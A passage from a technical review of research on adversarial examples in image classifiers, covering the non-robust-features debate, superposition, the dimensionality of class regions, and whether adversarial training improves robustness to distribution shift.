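Evidence that involves no attack supports the same conclusion. In 2019, Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs until only the finest detail remained and the pictures looked plain gray to people. A network trained on these images still reached about 50% accuracy across 1,000 classes.

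### Flaws that belong to one network

The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially skeptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reran the relabeling experiment and got it to work. Both also found limits to what it proves.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raises the concern that a perturbation can add a faint trace of a visible pattern as well as a fragile one. When the new labels are random, the visible patterns carry no information about them at first, so even a trace gives the new network something to learn. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the images with random labels, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the figure for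 the ImageNet subset. The leak is more serious when compared with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. For the images relabeled by a fixed rule, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no learnable features. The attack pushes one network toward the wrong label while pushing ten similar networks toward the right one. At 8/255 it fooled its target 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network, 0.8% of the attacks also worked, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these images, the new network got 2.5% of real test images right, compared with 23.7% for PGD images.

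Nakkiran also made an artificial task in which no fragile feature exists. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the mislabeled ones, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the mislabeled images.

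Ilyas's group accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write that they never meant to deny that such flaws exist. They argue that repairing the flaws would not be enough, because fragile features would still help a network make accurate predictions.

The share of each kind of error depends on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting parameters. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs substantially, it probably alters features that all of them learned from the data. If their outputs barely change, it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizable share of the successful attacks at very small budgets exploited such flaws, while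 at larger budgets most used shared features. Adversarially trained networks were especially resistant to attacks that exploit such flaws.

Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and color changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the images made to fool one network alone went back to the correct label. If a slight crop can undo a flaw's effect, the flaw is unlikely to cause many errors on unfamiliar data without an attacker. Fragile features, by contrast, come from the data, and many networks share them, so a change in the data could affect all of those networks together.

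The fragile features may also be useful only when networks learn from labels, as they did in the experiments by Ilyas's group and *Distill*'s commenters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tried three kinds of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Robust features worked almost as well there as natural images, while fragile ones were hardly usable. The fragile features therefore look like shortcuts for one way of learning, although such shortcuts can still predict labels accurately on new photographs of the same kind.

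Ilyas and colleagues also reported a way to remove fragile features from a dataset. They rebuilt the training images so that mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. By their measure, the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

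### How many images a network calls a cat

A different explanation concerns the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026) start from an image of random pixel values and adjust it along the gradient until the network gives a class such as "cat" a probability above 90%. They repeat this many times and estimate how many dimensions the resulting images spread over.

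The main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the images' main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Three variances of 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction. A second method estimates the dimension from the distances between neighboring images, but for networks it gives only a lower bound.

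| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Neighbor-distance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to a class by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Real photographs of a class | about 10 | about 20 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so by the first measure the ordinary network's "cats" fill almost the whole space. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave a similar result. The images it matched to a string of random letters spread over as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

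A set that fills more dimensions is closer to every other image. If a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance to it from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. In a simulation of the whole expression, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. The theory therefore predicts that robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions, lying farther away. Salvatore's group found both trends across 18 networks of varying robustness.

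The sampling method probably creates part of this pattern. It starts from random pixel values, which already spread over all 3,072 dimensions. If a slight change makes a fragile network classify noise as a cat, the finished images are still mostly noise, and the measure is almost bound to be near 3,072. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. The comparison with people is also uneven because it uses photographs from a dataset, and people would recognize a cat in many drawings and damaged pictures that the dataset lacks.

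A deliberate search can find images that look like noise to a person but that an ordinary network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence, so the network's confidence is poor protection against unfamiliar inputs. For the most robust networks, the same search produced a few recognizable horses, dogs and deer. These searches don't show how often a network is confident about noise that nobody has adjusted.

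### Features that share space

Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks store information. Many researchers think that a network represents each concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 100 values can have only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more concepts if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most concepts are absent from any given image, so the overlaps rarely add up.

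Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores 100 concepts at right angles, plus a concept "cat" whose direction overlaps each of the others by 0.1. An image without a cat that contains three of the concepts at strength 1 gives a false "cat" reading of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The network can avoid this error by ignoring readings below 0.4. But an attacker who raises all 100 concepts by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, which is enough to pass the threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear cat and dog classifier, with concepts in place of pixels.

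Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then recover them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to use more superposition, and these networks were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition in the networks.

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing a network's robustness changes its superposition. They compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, that had gone through different amounts of adversarial training. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions,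 which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training may simplify a network's internal values in other ways. In the network's last stage, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, as expected if attacks work through many small overlaps.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct. This let them recompute the true label after every attack, which the error-region test requires and which is rarely possible for photographs. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between classes, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97,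 where 1 means identical. The share of attacks that also worked on a separately trained network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of classes became more similar.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary. The linear cat and dog classifier is consistent with this, because it has adversarial examples even though it computes a single score and has no concepts to overlap. Superposition is also compatible with the fragile features explanation, since superposition concerns how a network stores patterns and fragile features concern which patterns the data contains. Superposition is a reason to expect some errors on unfamiliar data, where concepts may appear in combinations that the training data lacked. But the effects of accidental overlaps with mixed signs would largely cancel, as random noise does in the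 linear classifier.

### Testing networks on other data

None of these explanations establishes that test accuracy overstates performance on unfamiliar data. Testing that claim requires such data, and researchers have built several kinds of benchmark to provide it.

The best-known kind of test on unfamiliar data alters ordinary images in ways not designed to fool a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) still uses its corruptions to test models that outline or locate objects. There are 15 types, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, frost and image compression, each at five levels of severity. Each test image therefore has 75 versions, and a network's score is its average accuracy over them, which makes this an average-case test.

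Another kind of test uses new photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although the networks that did best on the old test sets generally did best on the new ones. Nobody had attacked the networks or tried to make the images harder, so the drop is direct evidence that test accuracy overstates performance on slightly different data.

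In 2019, Hendrycks and other colleagues also collected 7,500 unmodified photographs of familiar objects that a standard network had misclassified. Another standard network classified only about 2% of them correctly. The researchers called the photographs "natural adversarial examples", a name that fits only the broad definition. The result shows that different networks share many of their mistakes, but the 2% is not an estimate of accuracy on new photographs in general, because the researchers kept only images that the first network got wrong.

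Fragile features probably cause some errors on unmodified photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 unmodified images. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the images, only the ordinary one was right on another 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. On familiar data, the features that adversarial training discourages therefore seem to help more than twice as often as they hurt.

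Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail to see whether it had misled the ordinary network on the 4.3%, and the network then got 31.8% of those images right. Some recovery was bound to happen, because the network had been wrong on all of them and any change could only help. Cropping 2% off the edges moved about a third of the images out of this group, but about as many others moved in. This would be expected if many of these images lie near a decision boundary, where any slight change tips some of them each way. Copying the fine detail of a misread image onto another picture caused the same mistake in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail doesn't mislead by itself.

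### Whether resisting attacks helps with other changes

The relabeling experiments support the claim that adversarial examples reveal a network's reliance on patterns that may not hold elsewhere. The benchmarks let us separate this from the claim that a network trained to resist adversarial examples will cope better with distribution shift. The experiments don't support that second claim, because a network that gives up one set of patterns may rely more on others that are just as unreliable under fog or in a new place.

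An average over all 15 corruptions can hide a gain on some and a large loss on others. Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog lowers the contrast of broad areas, and adversarial training makes networks depend more on broad patterns and less on fine detail. The same training improved accuracy under disturbances to fine detail, in line with Ford's finding that it helps with random noise.

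Taori and colleagues ran the widest early comparison in 2020, testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They measured whether a model did better on new data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. For example, if models that score 76% on the usual test typically score 64% on a new set of photographs, a model that scores 76% and 70% has gained robustness, while one that scores 80% and 68% may just be more accurate overall. By this standard, robustness to artificial changes, including small perturbations, mostly didn't carry over to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but it closed only part of the gap between accuracy on the usual test and accuracy on new data.

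Goodfellow complained in 2018 that the best defenses gave no protection beyond the norm limit. Talluri's tests found large losses in protection even between one norm and another, a much smaller change than going from norm-limited perturbations to changes in weather.

Recent results are mixed. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings. This doesn't contradict Taori's result, which concerned photographs, but it is evidence against a general rule that adversarial training never helps.

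*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tested networks on three sets of corrupted images and two sets of new photographs. Its method, which adapts only part of a large pretrained network, lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than adversarial training of the full network on three of the five sets. This compares forms of adversarial training with each other, so it doesn't settle whether they beat ordinary training. A network can also lose a smaller share of its accuracy and still be less accurate. One that falls from 80% to 68% loses 15% of its accuracy and one that falls from 95% to 76% loses 20%, but the second is still right more often.

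The pictures that Reznik and Sipper created to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree also test how the classifiers handle unfamiliar data. The pictures are far from any training photograph, so training against small perturbations does not directly teach the classifiers how to label them.

On pictures designed to make pairs of them disagree, the study's four main classifiers matched people's choices between the two categories 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them. A classifier with the same category boundaries as people would have scored about 86% and pushed the average of the others below 50%, but none of the four came close to that score.

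The 17 other robust classifiers in the study are better evidence of a general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that scored higher under attack did not agree detectably more with people, although 17 models are only enough to detect a strong relationship.

Reznik and Sipper tested only robust classifiers, so their results can't show whether adversarial training made these models agree with people more than ordinary training would have. A 2020 study by Golan and colleagues, which they cite, made that comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about a picture, people tended to side with the robust one. Adversarial training may therefore improve agreement with people on some strange images and still leave a large gap.

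A more direct way to handle a particular kind of shift is to train on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* replaces the norm budget with a model of natural variation, which describes how images change with some nuisance factor. If nobody can write such a model by hand, it can be learned from data before the classifier is trained. The classifier then trains against the changes the model produces. This approach needs examples or a description of the variation in advance, so it can't prepare a network for a kind of change nobody has thought of.
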